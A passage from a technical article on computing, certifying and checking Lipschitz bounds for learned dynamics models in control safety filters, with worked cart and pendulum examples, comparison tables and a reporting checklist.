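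These numbers are why practitioners estimate the constant of f − g from data. The recorded errors of a good model are small and change slowly, so the estimate is low and the filter becomes usable. The planner by Knuth and colleagues, for example, needs a constant below 1. The sum rule can rarely provide one, because the next state is close to the current one over a short time step, so f and g usually have constants of about 1 or more, which add up to about 2 or more.

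The estimate gives up the certificate, however, and a proven bound on g can't restore it, because the calculation no longer uses that bound.

### Faster bounds for large networks

The LipSDP matrix is mostly zeros, because each hidden layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. Xue and colleagues use this pattern, called chordal sparsity, to replace the condition on the large matrix with conditions on smaller matrices that each cover two neighbouring layers. For 50 layers of 50 units, the large matrix has about 2,450 rows and the smaller ones about 100 each. The two formulations have the same optimum, so the faster one gives an equally tight bound. In the tests, the speed-up was largest for networks with more than 20 layers.

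*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) computes a Lipschitz bound one layer at a time. A matrix M contains all the information the proof needs from the earlier layers, and each step updates it with the next layer's weights and multipliers. This decomposition is exact, because the condition for the whole network holds exactly when the conditions for all the layers do. The method loses accuracy because it chooses each layer's multipliers using only the next layer's weights and can't revise earlier choices. The paper reports speed-ups of up to several thousand times on deeper networks, with bounds very close to those of earlier methods and sometimes better.

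*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that the memory ECLipsE needs doesn't grow with the network's depth. It also describes EP-LipSDP, which rewrites LipSDP as an optimisation over eigenvalues and keeps the optimal bound.

ECLipsE-Fast replaces each small SDP with a formula. For one hidden layer, every unit gets the same multiplier t, and the bound follows from

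t = c/‖W₀‖², M = 2tI − t²W₀W₀ᵀ, L = √‖W₁M⁻¹W₁ᵀ‖,

with c = 1. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* shows that any c between 0 and 2 gives a valid bound, and that 1 isn't always the best choice. The ramp and identity networks from the previous section show how much c can matter. For the ramp network the formula gives √(2/c), which falls from 1.41 at c = 1 towards the true value of 1 as c approaches 2. For the identity network, c = 1 is the best choice and gives 2, while c = 1.99 gives 14.2.

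Every value gives a valid bound, so the engineer can try many and keep the smallest result. The 2025 paper does this and adds three more formulas, which can give each unit its own multiplier. On networks trained on MNIST, with three layers of 100 to 400 units, the best formula gave bounds 3% to 8% lower than ECLipsE-Fast's. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 units, the best formula lowered the bound by 9%, from 74.6 to 67.6. The best formula differed between the two cases, and setting c = 1.3 tightened the bound on the trained networks but loosened it on the random ones.

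LipLT takes another route. It writes each ReLU as half its input plus a remainder whose slope is between −½ and ½. The halves are linear, so the method can multiply their weight matrices together before taking a norm, and opposite signs cancel. For one hidden layer the bound is

½‖W₁W₀‖ + ½‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖.

Fazlyab and colleagues prove that their bound is never looser than the product of the layers' norms. The number of matrix norms needed to compute it grows with the square of the network's depth, but a GPU can compute many of them in parallel.

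| Bound | Ramp network | Identity network |
|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 2 | 2 |
| ECLipsE-Fast (c = 1) | 1.41 | 2 |
| Same formula with c = 1.99 | 1.003 | 14.2 |
| LipLT | 1 | 2 |
| LipSDP | 1 | 2 |
| True constant | 1 | 1 |

The previous section showed that a method must use the biases as well as the weights to certify a Lipschitz bound below 2 for the identity network.

### Local bounds on the operating region

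A filter needs a constant only for the states and commands it may compare. On a limited region, many hidden units use only part of their activation curve. For example, a tanh unit whose input stays between 1 and 2 has slopes between 0.07 and 0.42 instead of between 0 and 1.

Bound propagation finds these ranges by pushing intervals through the network, starting from the input region. For inputs between 0.1 and 1, the first unit of the identity network is always active and the second is always inactive, so the bound drops from 2 to the true value of 1.

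Xu and Sivaranjani's local method combines this idea with layer-by-layer certificates. Its region is a ball around a chosen input. At each layer, the method bounds how far each unit's input can move as the network's input varies within the ball, narrows that unit's slope range accordingly, and passes the result to the next layer. Computing time grows linearly with depth, and one variant uses only closed-form formulas. The paper reports significantly tighter bounds than global methods.

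The engineer can use such a bound in the margin by centring a ball on each training point and setting its radius to the largest distance at which the filter uses that point. A data set of 10,000 points then needs 10,000 certificates, so a closed formula helps.

On larger regions, many units may switch on or off, and the ranges widen back towards the global ones. Branch and bound splits the region into smaller parts and bounds each one separately. For inputs between −1 and 1, both units of the identity network may be active or inactive, and the propagated bound is 2 again. Splitting the interval at zero gives a bound of 1 on each half. The path between any two inputs stays within these halves, and the network's slope along it never exceeds 1, so 1 is a valid bound for the whole interval.

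*ExLipBaB* (2026) applies branch and bound to piecewise linear networks, including those with GroupSort activations. It keeps dividing the problem until no unit in a part is undecided, which makes that part's constant known exactly. It discards any part whose upper bound is below a constant already found elsewhere. If it runs to the end, it returns the exact constant, even for the whole input space, and if the user stops it early, it returns a lower and an upper bound. Bounds of 1.30 and 1.35, for example, prove that the upper bound is at most 4% too high, which LipSDP alone can't show.

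The other exact method, mixed-integer programming, gives each undecided ReLU a binary variable. Luo notes that the method is limited to small networks. In the worst case, both exact methods have to search an enormous number of activity patterns.

Splitting the input region also requires much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Cutting each of five inputs into ten intervals produces 100,000 boxes. Even if the local constant for g is exact, the sum rule still adds it to the constant for f, so restricting the region substantially improves the margin only if f is also much less steep there.

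### Networks with a built-in limit

An engineer can choose a limit on the Lipschitz constant first and train a network that can't exceed it, instead of certifying a finished network. If every layer has a norm of at most 1 and the activation functions have slopes of at most 1, the whole network has a constant of at most 1. Multiplying its output by 0.05 lowers the limit to 0.05.

Brau and colleagues describe several ways to keep the layers within the limit. One adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as a weight matrix gets further from orthogonal. Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector, so they have norm 1. But training must also fit the data, and the final weights only approximately meet the limit. A proof then has to use the norms computed after training.

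Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Most implementations compute that norm with the power method, which can return too low a value. If it returns 1.974 instead of 2, as in the previous section's example, the normalised layer has a norm of 1.013, and for ten such layers the product of their norms is 1.14. Brau and colleagues recommend approaching the norm from above, as Gram iteration does.

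Direct parameterisation leaves no such gap in exact arithmetic. The optimiser adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into weights that meet the limit. The Cayley transform, for example, uses

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with A = θ − θᵀ.

W is orthogonal for every θ, so ordinary training can't break the constraint. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), W is a rotation by 90 degrees. The engineer can compute W once after training and store it, so the network runs as fast as an ordinary one. Other formulas enforce the LipSDP condition, which limits the whole network without requiring every layer to have a norm of at most 1. Fazlyab and colleagues note that a design of this kind can't handle skip connections.

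Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant reduces its accuracy. The table shows the share of unperturbed test images that networks classify correctly in the comparison by Fazlyab and colleagues. GloRo and CRM limit the constant through the training loss, where GloRo bounds it with the norm product and CRM with LipLT. SLL builds the limit into the network's layers.

| Data set | Standard training | GloRo | CRM | SLL |
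|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0% | 92.9% | 96.3% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 71.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 35.9% | 35.5% | 24.0% | 26.6% |

These losses may not carry over to models of dynamics. The classifiers also had to keep their decisions stable under perturbations, and the networks differ in size as well as training method. For dynamics, a short calculation gives the unavoidable loss. Suppose two recorded outputs differ by s times the distance d between their inputs, and the network's constant is at most L. Its two predictions can differ by at most L · d, so at least one of them is wrong by

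(s − L) · d/2.

With s = 1.36, L = 1 and d = 0.5, that error is at least 0.09. The engineer can see it in the recorded errors and tell that the limit is too strict.

A loose bound harms these networks differently. If each layer has a norm of at most 1 but the directions the layers stretch most don't line up, the network's true Lipschitz constant may be 0.3 when the design allows 1. The proof remains valid, but the network can't use the full slope it was allowed. Fazlyab and colleagues warn that deep stacks of such layers can become "overly contractive" for this reason.

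The choice of activation function also affects what a norm-limited network can represent. Brau and colleagues report that ordinary ReLU networks with norm-limited layers can't represent the absolute value function with its full slope of 1. Residual ReLU networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on a bounded closed region. The proof covers only functions with a single output, and it is an open question whether it extends to functions with several outputs, which nearly every model of dynamics has.

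### Attention layers

Some engineers feed a history of recent states to a transformer. Its attention layers treat each state as a token and replace it with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of pairs of tokens, so these layers have no finite global Lipschitz constant.

Suppose a self-attention layer has three tokens with the values 0, s and −s, and all of its own weights are 1. The layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all three, where each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its product with the token being replaced. For the token at 0, the three weights are equal. Raising this token slightly shifts weight from −s to s, and the slope of its output with respect to its own value is (2s² + 1)/3. This slope is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

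Researchers have modified the attention layer to give it a global Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues describe a version that computes the weights from squared distances between tokens instead of dot products. Its constant is finite, but the bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer uses a scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between tokens and not on their magnitude.

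LipsFormer also replaces layer normalisation, the step that rescales each token to a fixed variance. The gain of that step grows without limit as the token's variance approaches zero. Common implementations add a small number such as 10⁻⁵ to the variance, which caps the gain at about 316 per layer, but this is still far too large for a useful norm product.

Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider these transformer designs better suited to stabilising training than to certification. A small feedforward network is currently the easier choice for a safety filter that needs a certified constant.

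### Learning only the residual

The sum rule gives a poor margin because g repeats most of the behaviour of f. The engineer can avoid this by building the shared part into the model as a known function f₀ and training a network n to predict what remains:

g(z) = f₀(z) + n(z).

The model error is then

f − g = (f − f₀) − n,

and its constant is at most L(f − f₀) + L(n). The slope of f₀ cancels exactly, however steep it is. The engineer must certify n by itself for this calculation, because a bound on g as a whole would bring the slope of f₀ back in.

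The simplest choice for f₀ is the current state, so that the network predicts the change over one step. In the pendulum's one-step equations with k up to 12, this change has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.6. If the network's bound is also 0.6, the two sum to 1.2 instead of 2.76.

Subtracting a physical model f₀ reduces the Lipschitz constant much more. If f₀ uses k = 9.81 and the true k is between 8 and 12, the constant of f − f₀ is at most 0.11 (from the section on physical knowledge). If one measurement narrows k to between 9.5 and 10.5, setting k = 10 in f₀ lowers this bound to 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The table uses a recorded error of 0.02 and a distance of 0.3 throughout.

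| Model | Bound on the constant of f − g | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Network predicts the next state | 1.36 + 1.4 = 2.76 | 0.85 |
| Network predicts the change in state | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.38 |
| Pendulum equations plus network, k from 8 to 12 | 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16 | 0.068 |
| Pendulum equations plus network, k from 9.5 to 10.5 | 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.075 | 0.043 |

The last margin is smaller than the 0.05 that an error constant of 0.1 would give, and it rests on a proven bound, provided the equations describe the system.

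The network can now be the largest term, so the engineer should check whether it improves the certified margin. It lowers the error at the data but adds L(n) to the constant. At a distance d from the data, the margin improves only if the network reduces the recorded error by more than L(n) · d. With L(n) = 0.05 and d = 0.3, that is 0.015. If f₀ alone is within 0.03 of the recorded states, a network that brings the error down to 0.02 makes the margin worse, because it reduces the error by only 0.01. A built-in limit helps because the engineer can set L(n) before training and compare several values.

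The approach helps less with long predictions. A smaller constant for f − g lowers the one-step margin, but how fast errors grow still depends on the slope of the full system or the full model. With k = 9.81 in f₀, the bound on g is 1.29 + 0.05 = 1.34, and the error bound after 20 steps is still about 1,020 times the one-step bound.

The certificate also depends on f₀ having the right form. If the equations for f₀ leave out a rubber end stop, the stop's entire slope is in f − f₀, and even a tight certified bound on n can't reveal the omission.

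## What an underestimated constant does, and how to check for one

If the Lipschitz constant is too low, the filter approves commands with too small a margin. It otherwise runs as usual, with no error message or failed optimisation to signal the problem.

### A command that passes every check

Suppose a cart's position must stay below 1, and the learned model g predicts that a command will take it to 0.93. The nearest data point is 0.3 away, the model's error there is 0.02, and the engineer has estimated from samples that the Lipschitz constant of f − g is 0.1. The error margin is

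0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.05.

The filter therefore takes 0.98 as the worst case and accepts the command. If the true constant is 0.6, the error can reach

0.02 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.20,

and the cart can end up at 1.13. With the correct constant, the filter would have rejected every prediction of 0.80 or more at this distance from the data.

Every check in the filter still passes, because none of them measures f at the new state. The sum 0.93 + 0.05 is below 1. The new state is within the trusted distance of the data, if the filter has such a limit. The constant agrees with the recorded transitions because the engineer computed it from them. Any certificate for g also remains correct, since it doesn't cover f.

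The theorem behind the filter is still correct, but it doesn't apply here. It states that the error stays within the margin if L is at least the Lipschitz constant of f − g, and this L is smaller. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* points out that a Lipschitz assumption can turn finitely many samples into a guarantee of no violations, whereas the scenario approach always allows a small share of them. If the constant is underestimated, however, the Lipschitz argument guarantees nothing, not even that violations are few.

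The cart may still stay safe by luck. An error of 0.20 occurs only if f − g changes at its steepest rate all the way from the data point to the new state. If the error points away from the limit, the cart stops short of 0.93. The cart can reach the limit only if the error is at least 0.07, which requires an average slope of at least

(0.07 − 0.02)/0.3 ≈ 0.17

between the two points. This break-even constant tells the engineer how much underestimation the command can tolerate, and calculating it doesn't require the true constant. Here the estimate of 0.1 could be too low by a factor of 1.67 without putting the cart at risk.

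If the cart crosses the limit, the later steps lose their guarantee as well. Many filters rely on a proof that a safe command exists whenever the current state is in the safe set. At 1.13 the cart is outside that set, so the filter may find no acceptable command.

### Experiments with wrong assumptions

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often a wrong assumption leads to unsafe trials in the tuning algorithm SafeOpt. They generated a function with a kernel norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times for each configuration. With the correct norm, no run tried an unsafe setting. With a norm bound of 2.5, however, 13.4% of runs did (1,338), although the chosen confidence level allowed only 1%. With a common heuristic, which fixes the confidence interval at two standard deviations instead of calculating its width, 28.6% of runs were unsafe (2,862).

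A wrong kernel norm and a wrong confidence width caused these failures. SafeOpt also uses a Lipschitz constant, but these runs didn't test a wrong one. The table gives Fiedler and colleagues' results for 100 functions, including those for LoSBO, a variant that relies only on a Lipschitz bound and a noise bound for safety.

| Setting | Runs that did not start | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function |
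|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, fixed width of two standard deviations | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 |

The 1,338 and 2,862 unsafe runs are for the worst function in each row. With the norm bound of 2.5, the average failure rate was below the allowed 1%, so a test that averaged over many functions would not have revealed a problem. But a machine has one particular function, and the worst of the 100 failed at more than 13 times the allowed rate.

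Another of their tests is closer to using a Lipschitz constant that is too low. They made the kernel's length scale four times too long, so the algorithm assumed a smoother function than the real one. The paper reports safety violations in 12.57% of all runs. It also reports 943 violations in 10,000 runs, or 9.43%, for the worst function. The worst function can't have a lower rate than the average, so at least one figure must be wrong.

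*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested a Lipschitz constant that was too low. Its method, ForeReach, examines a fixed sequence of commands before a robot executes it. The user supplies a nominal model, some recorded one-step transitions, a noise limit and a Lipschitz bound on the model error. ForeReach first checks that the bound is consistent with every pair of recorded errors. It then uses set-membership envelopes to compute a tube that should contain the real trajectory. It certifies the sequence only if the tube avoids all obstacles and stays inside the domain where the bound applies.

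In the test, the model error was flat at every sampled point and grew only above a certain speed. Its steepest slope in the tested region was about 32 times the declared bound, but the samples were consistent with the bound, so the check passed. Without noise, ForeReach certified a sequence that drove the system into an obstacle. With bounded noise, the same bound passed again, and ForeReach correctly rejected the sequence, but only because the allowance for noise had widened the tube so much. When Huang and colleagues halved the declared bound, the check rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions.

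They also ran three slope estimators on this kind of model error, and all of them returned 0.000: LACKI, Strongin's method and one modelled on the work of Knuth and colleagues.

Huang and colleagues designed the example so that the samples would miss the steep region. The example proves that this failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often it happens on real machines.

### Searching for steep pairs

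A single pair of measurements can refute a Lipschitz constant. Let eᵢ and eⱼ be the recorded model errors at zᵢ and zⱼ, each within v of its true value. If

‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖ > L · ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ + 2v,

then L and v can't both be right. No number of agreeing pairs proves that they are, since the function can still be steeper between the samples. The engineer should therefore look for pairs that are likely to break the inequality, instead of collecting more pairs that agree with it.

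The search should use held-out transitions, because training can make the errors at the training points artificially small. Knuth and colleagues collect a second set of samples for their estimate but take them near the training data, which suits a planner that stays near that data. To test a constant for a larger domain, the engineer also needs samples near the domain's edges, such as at the highest speeds and the largest commands. In the ForeReach example, only samples above the critical speed could have exposed the error.

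The comparison should use the errors themselves, not just their sizes. Suppose the error is +0.02 at a data point and −0.04 at a held-out state 0.3 away. The second error is within the margin of 0.05, so it passes the margin test. But the two errors differ by 0.06, so the slope between them is 0.2, twice the assumed constant. Without noise, any error that exceeds the margin also breaks the pair inequality, so the pair test detects everything the margin test does and sometimes more.

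Once the engineer has found two points between which the error changes fairly steeply, they can measure the error at the midpoint to split the pair into two shorter pairs. By the triangle inequality, at least one of these is at least as steep as the original. Repeating this with the steeper half leads towards a steep region on the line between the points. The search can miss steeper regions elsewhere, so it should start from many pairs. If the slope keeps doubling each time the distance halves, the function probably has a jump and therefore no finite Lipschitz constant.

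Noise limits what this check can detect. If v is 0.01, two points with a slope of 0.6 between them are certain to refute a constant of 0.1 only if they are more than 0.08 apart. At shorter distances, noise can hide the violation.

Setting a real machine to an exact midpoint is often impractical, and starting it near a dangerous state may be too risky, so part of the search has to run in a simulator. A steep pair found in simulation is a reason to test the same region on the real machine or to raise the constant.

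A calculated bound is a stronger check when the equations are known. Huang and colleagues derived one for their simulated vehicle, whose heading error depends on speed and steering angle. The proven bound with respect to steering angle is 0.4077. The declared value was 0.6096, which included a safety factor of 1.5. Without that factor, it would have been 0.4064, slightly below the proven bound, so the calculation would not have confirmed it.

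### Recomputing after a change

A Lipschitz constant applies to one function on one domain, and either can change during a project. If the engineer lets the cart run at higher speeds, the domain grows and the old constant may be too low, even though neither f nor g has changed.

Retraining changes g and therefore f − g. Suppose f has a slope of 2 in some region and retraining lowers the model's slope there from 1.9 to 1.6. The slope of f − g rises from 0.1 to 0.4, even if the new model fits the data better on average. The engineer can repeat the pair test without new experiments by subtracting the new model's predictions from the recorded next states.

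A change to the machine itself, such as a heavier load, worn tyres or new motor software, is more serious because it changes f, so the old transitions come from a different system. The engineer has to collect new data and check whether the intervals for the physical parameters still contain the true values.

Some training methods penalise slopes above a target, but the finished network can still have slopes above it. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) applies such a penalty to image classifiers. Raising the penalty's weight reduced the share of sampled pairs whose slope exceeded the target on all three data sets, but never to zero. An engineer who trains a dynamics model this way therefore has to certify it again after each retraining.

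### Monitoring while the system runs

The filter can test the constant again after each step of the running system. It has already calculated the margin for the command, and after the step it can measure the next state and compute the actual error. It should compare that error with the margin and also run the pair test on the new transition against the stored ones. With 10,000 stored transitions, the pair test takes 10,000 simple comparisons per step.

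The result arrives one step late. Suppose g predicts 0.70 at a distance of 0.3 from the data, and the cart ends up at 0.82. The error of 0.12 exceeds the margin of 0.05, and the slope to the data point is at least

(0.12 − 0.02)/0.3 ≈ 0.33.

This refutes the constant of 0.1 while the cart is still well below the limit. But if the first error of this size occurs when the prediction is 0.93, the cart is already at 1.05 when the monitor detects it, so monitoring prevents harm only if the first violation occurs where it is harmless.

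A long record without violations can also be misleading, because a filter that stays near its data rarely meets the pairs that would refute its constant. If the cart is always within 0.02 of a data point, a true slope of 0.6 changes the error from that point by at most 0.012. With v = 0.01, the pair test reacts only to differences above

0.1 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.022,

so it usually finds nothing. The filter also makes such pairs rarer by its own choices, since its margin grows with the distance from the data and it rejects more of the distant commands. Thousands of uneventful steps then say little about the first command that takes the cart 0.3 away.

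Huang and colleagues report a related effect for a method that sets one error limit from all recorded errors. When plans left the region with data, the method's tube contained 42% of the real trajectories after 25 recorded transitions, but only 4.5% after 400. The additional transitions came from the same region, so they narrowed the tube without providing information about the dynamics outside that region.

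The engineer can make monitoring more informative by sending the system to points away from its data where a large error would do no harm. If g predicts that a command will take the cart to a position of 0.30, the cart reaches the limit only if the error is at least 0.70. A few hundred such commands, each about 0.3 from the nearest data point, test the constant better than thousands of routine steps. The engineer still needs a reason to believe that the error will stay below 0.70, and the results don't cover steep regions that occur only near the limit.

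### Raising the constant after a violation

When a violation appears, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the system is still safe. ForeReach stops certifying plans once one pair violates the declared bound. A running system then needs a fallback, such as a controlled stop or a return to a region where a separate proof applies. The engineer must verify this fallback in advance, without using the refuted constant.

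The next step is to find the cause. The constant may be too low, but the noise may also have exceeded its limit, or the machine may have changed. Raising L is the wrong remedy if a sensor is faulty, and no value of L is high enough if the function has a jump.

If L is too small, the slope computed from the violating pair is only a lower bound on the correct value. In the monitoring example, setting L to this slope, 0.33, raises the margin at a distance of 0.3 to about 0.12, up from 0.05, but the real error can still reach 0.20. A value based only on the violating pair is just another estimate, so a reliable one has to come from another source, such as a revised physical model that explains the steep slope.

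Some optimisation algorithms automatically raise their estimates of the Lipschitz constant. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (2024) estimates the constant with a Gaussian process and applies two corrections that increase the estimate when it is unreliable, including one for when there are few data. *Combining Bayesian Optimization and Lipschitz Optimization* (2018) multiplies the largest observed slope by the number of iterations and a fixed factor, so the estimate keeps growing. The paper warns that if the estimate grows too slowly, the algorithm can still discard the region that contains the best solution.

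A safety filter has no guarantee until the estimate reaches the true constant. If the largest observed slope stays at 0.1 and the fixed factor is 1, the estimate under the 2018 rule reaches 0.6 at the sixth iteration. If the largest observed slope stays at zero, the estimate never grows.

After raising L, the engineer must repeat every calculation that used the old value, including the one-step margin, the size of the trusted domain, the margins over the prediction horizon and any conditions checked on a grid. A plan or safe set that passed with the old constant may fail with the new one.

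### When the constant is too large

An obvious response to all this is to choose a very large constant, but this can also cause harm. With L = 3, the margin in the cart example is

0.02 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.92,

and the filter accepts only predictions below 0.08. If the cart is at 0.5 and can move at most 0.1 per step, no command passes. A cart can simply stop, but a quadrotor can't stop in mid-air without control, and a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may cause a collision. For such systems, a filter that often rejects every command is itself a hazard.

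Overestimates have also caused problems in safe optimisation. In the table above, the share of SafeOpt runs that never started rose from 30% with the correct kernel norm to 68% with twice that norm. In *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026), an overestimated Lipschitz constant kept the safe region from reaching the constraint boundary.

However, a moderate overestimate can do little harm. Huang and colleagues calculated bounds for their simulated vehicle from parameter intervals of different widths. They then took the safe plans that stay near the data and counted how many ForeReach certified.

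| Width of the parameter intervals | Size of the bound relative to the proven bound for known parameters | Safe plans certified |
|---|---|---|
| ±5% | 1.18 | 99.3% |
| ±10% | 1.61 | 97.5% |
| ±20% | 2.84 | 87.0% |

Even with a bound almost three times as large, ForeReach certified most of the safe plans and issued no false certificates for plans outside the region with data. It used 400 transitions, so a bound this loose would probably leave more safe plans uncertified where data are sparse.

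The form of the bound can matter more than its size. ForeReach uses a separate constant for each pair of input and output. In the vehicle, only the heading has a model error, and only speed and steering angle affect that error, so most of the constants are zero. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with a single constant, the tube left the permitted domain for every plan, and ForeReach certified none.

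The objection is therefore correct that a larger constant is not always safer for the machine. But an overestimate is easier to notice than an underestimate, because it causes rejected commands and failed feasibility checks, often before deployment. An underestimate makes the filter appear to work better. An engineer whose filter keeps stopping the machine may be tempted to lower L until the machine runs smoothly, without noticing that L is now too low.

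Data closer to the planned path can reduce the margin without lowering L. With the correct constant of 0.6, the filter can accept the prediction of 0.93 if a data point with the same error of 0.02 lies less than about 0.083 away. Huang and colleagues tested this with command sequences from a learned policy. Collecting the 400 transitions in the regions those sequences pass through raised the share of safe plans that ForeReach certified from 69.5% to 97.1%, with the same Lipschitz bound. Tighter parameter intervals and separate constants for separate outputs also help.

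If none of this leaves the filter enough admissible commands, the available knowledge doesn't support a guarantee for that task. The engineer can restrict the task or run the system without claiming the guarantee.

### What to report

Readers can judge a guarantee of this kind only if its report states the following:

- **The function.** Which function each constant belongs to (f, g, f − g or a combination with a controller), and where it enters the proof.
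- **The domain, norms and units.** The states and commands for which the constant holds, how the proof measures distance, and any scaling of the data.
- **The status of the number.** Whether it is a proven bound or an estimate, and what it rests on, such as physical equations with parameter intervals, a network certificate or samples.
- **The noise limit.** Its value, its justification, and whether it covers disturbances to the system as well as sensor errors.
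- **The samples behind an estimate.** How many there were, how the engineer chose them, the steepest observed slope, any safety factor, and the covering distance.
- **The confidence level.** What the probability refers to, whether it holds for a finite number of samples, and which assumptions it needs.
- **The search for counterexamples.** Where the engineer looked for steep pairs on held-out data and in simulation, and the steepest pair found.
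- **The break-even constant.** How large the true constant could be before the least protected command becomes unsafe.
- **The rejected commands.** How often the filter found no admissible command, what the system did then, and why that fallback is safe.
- **The monitoring rule.** Which measurements count as a violation, what happens immediately afterwards, and who must verify the new constant.
- **The version.** The model, software and hardware for which the guarantee holds, and the changes that require a new calculation.
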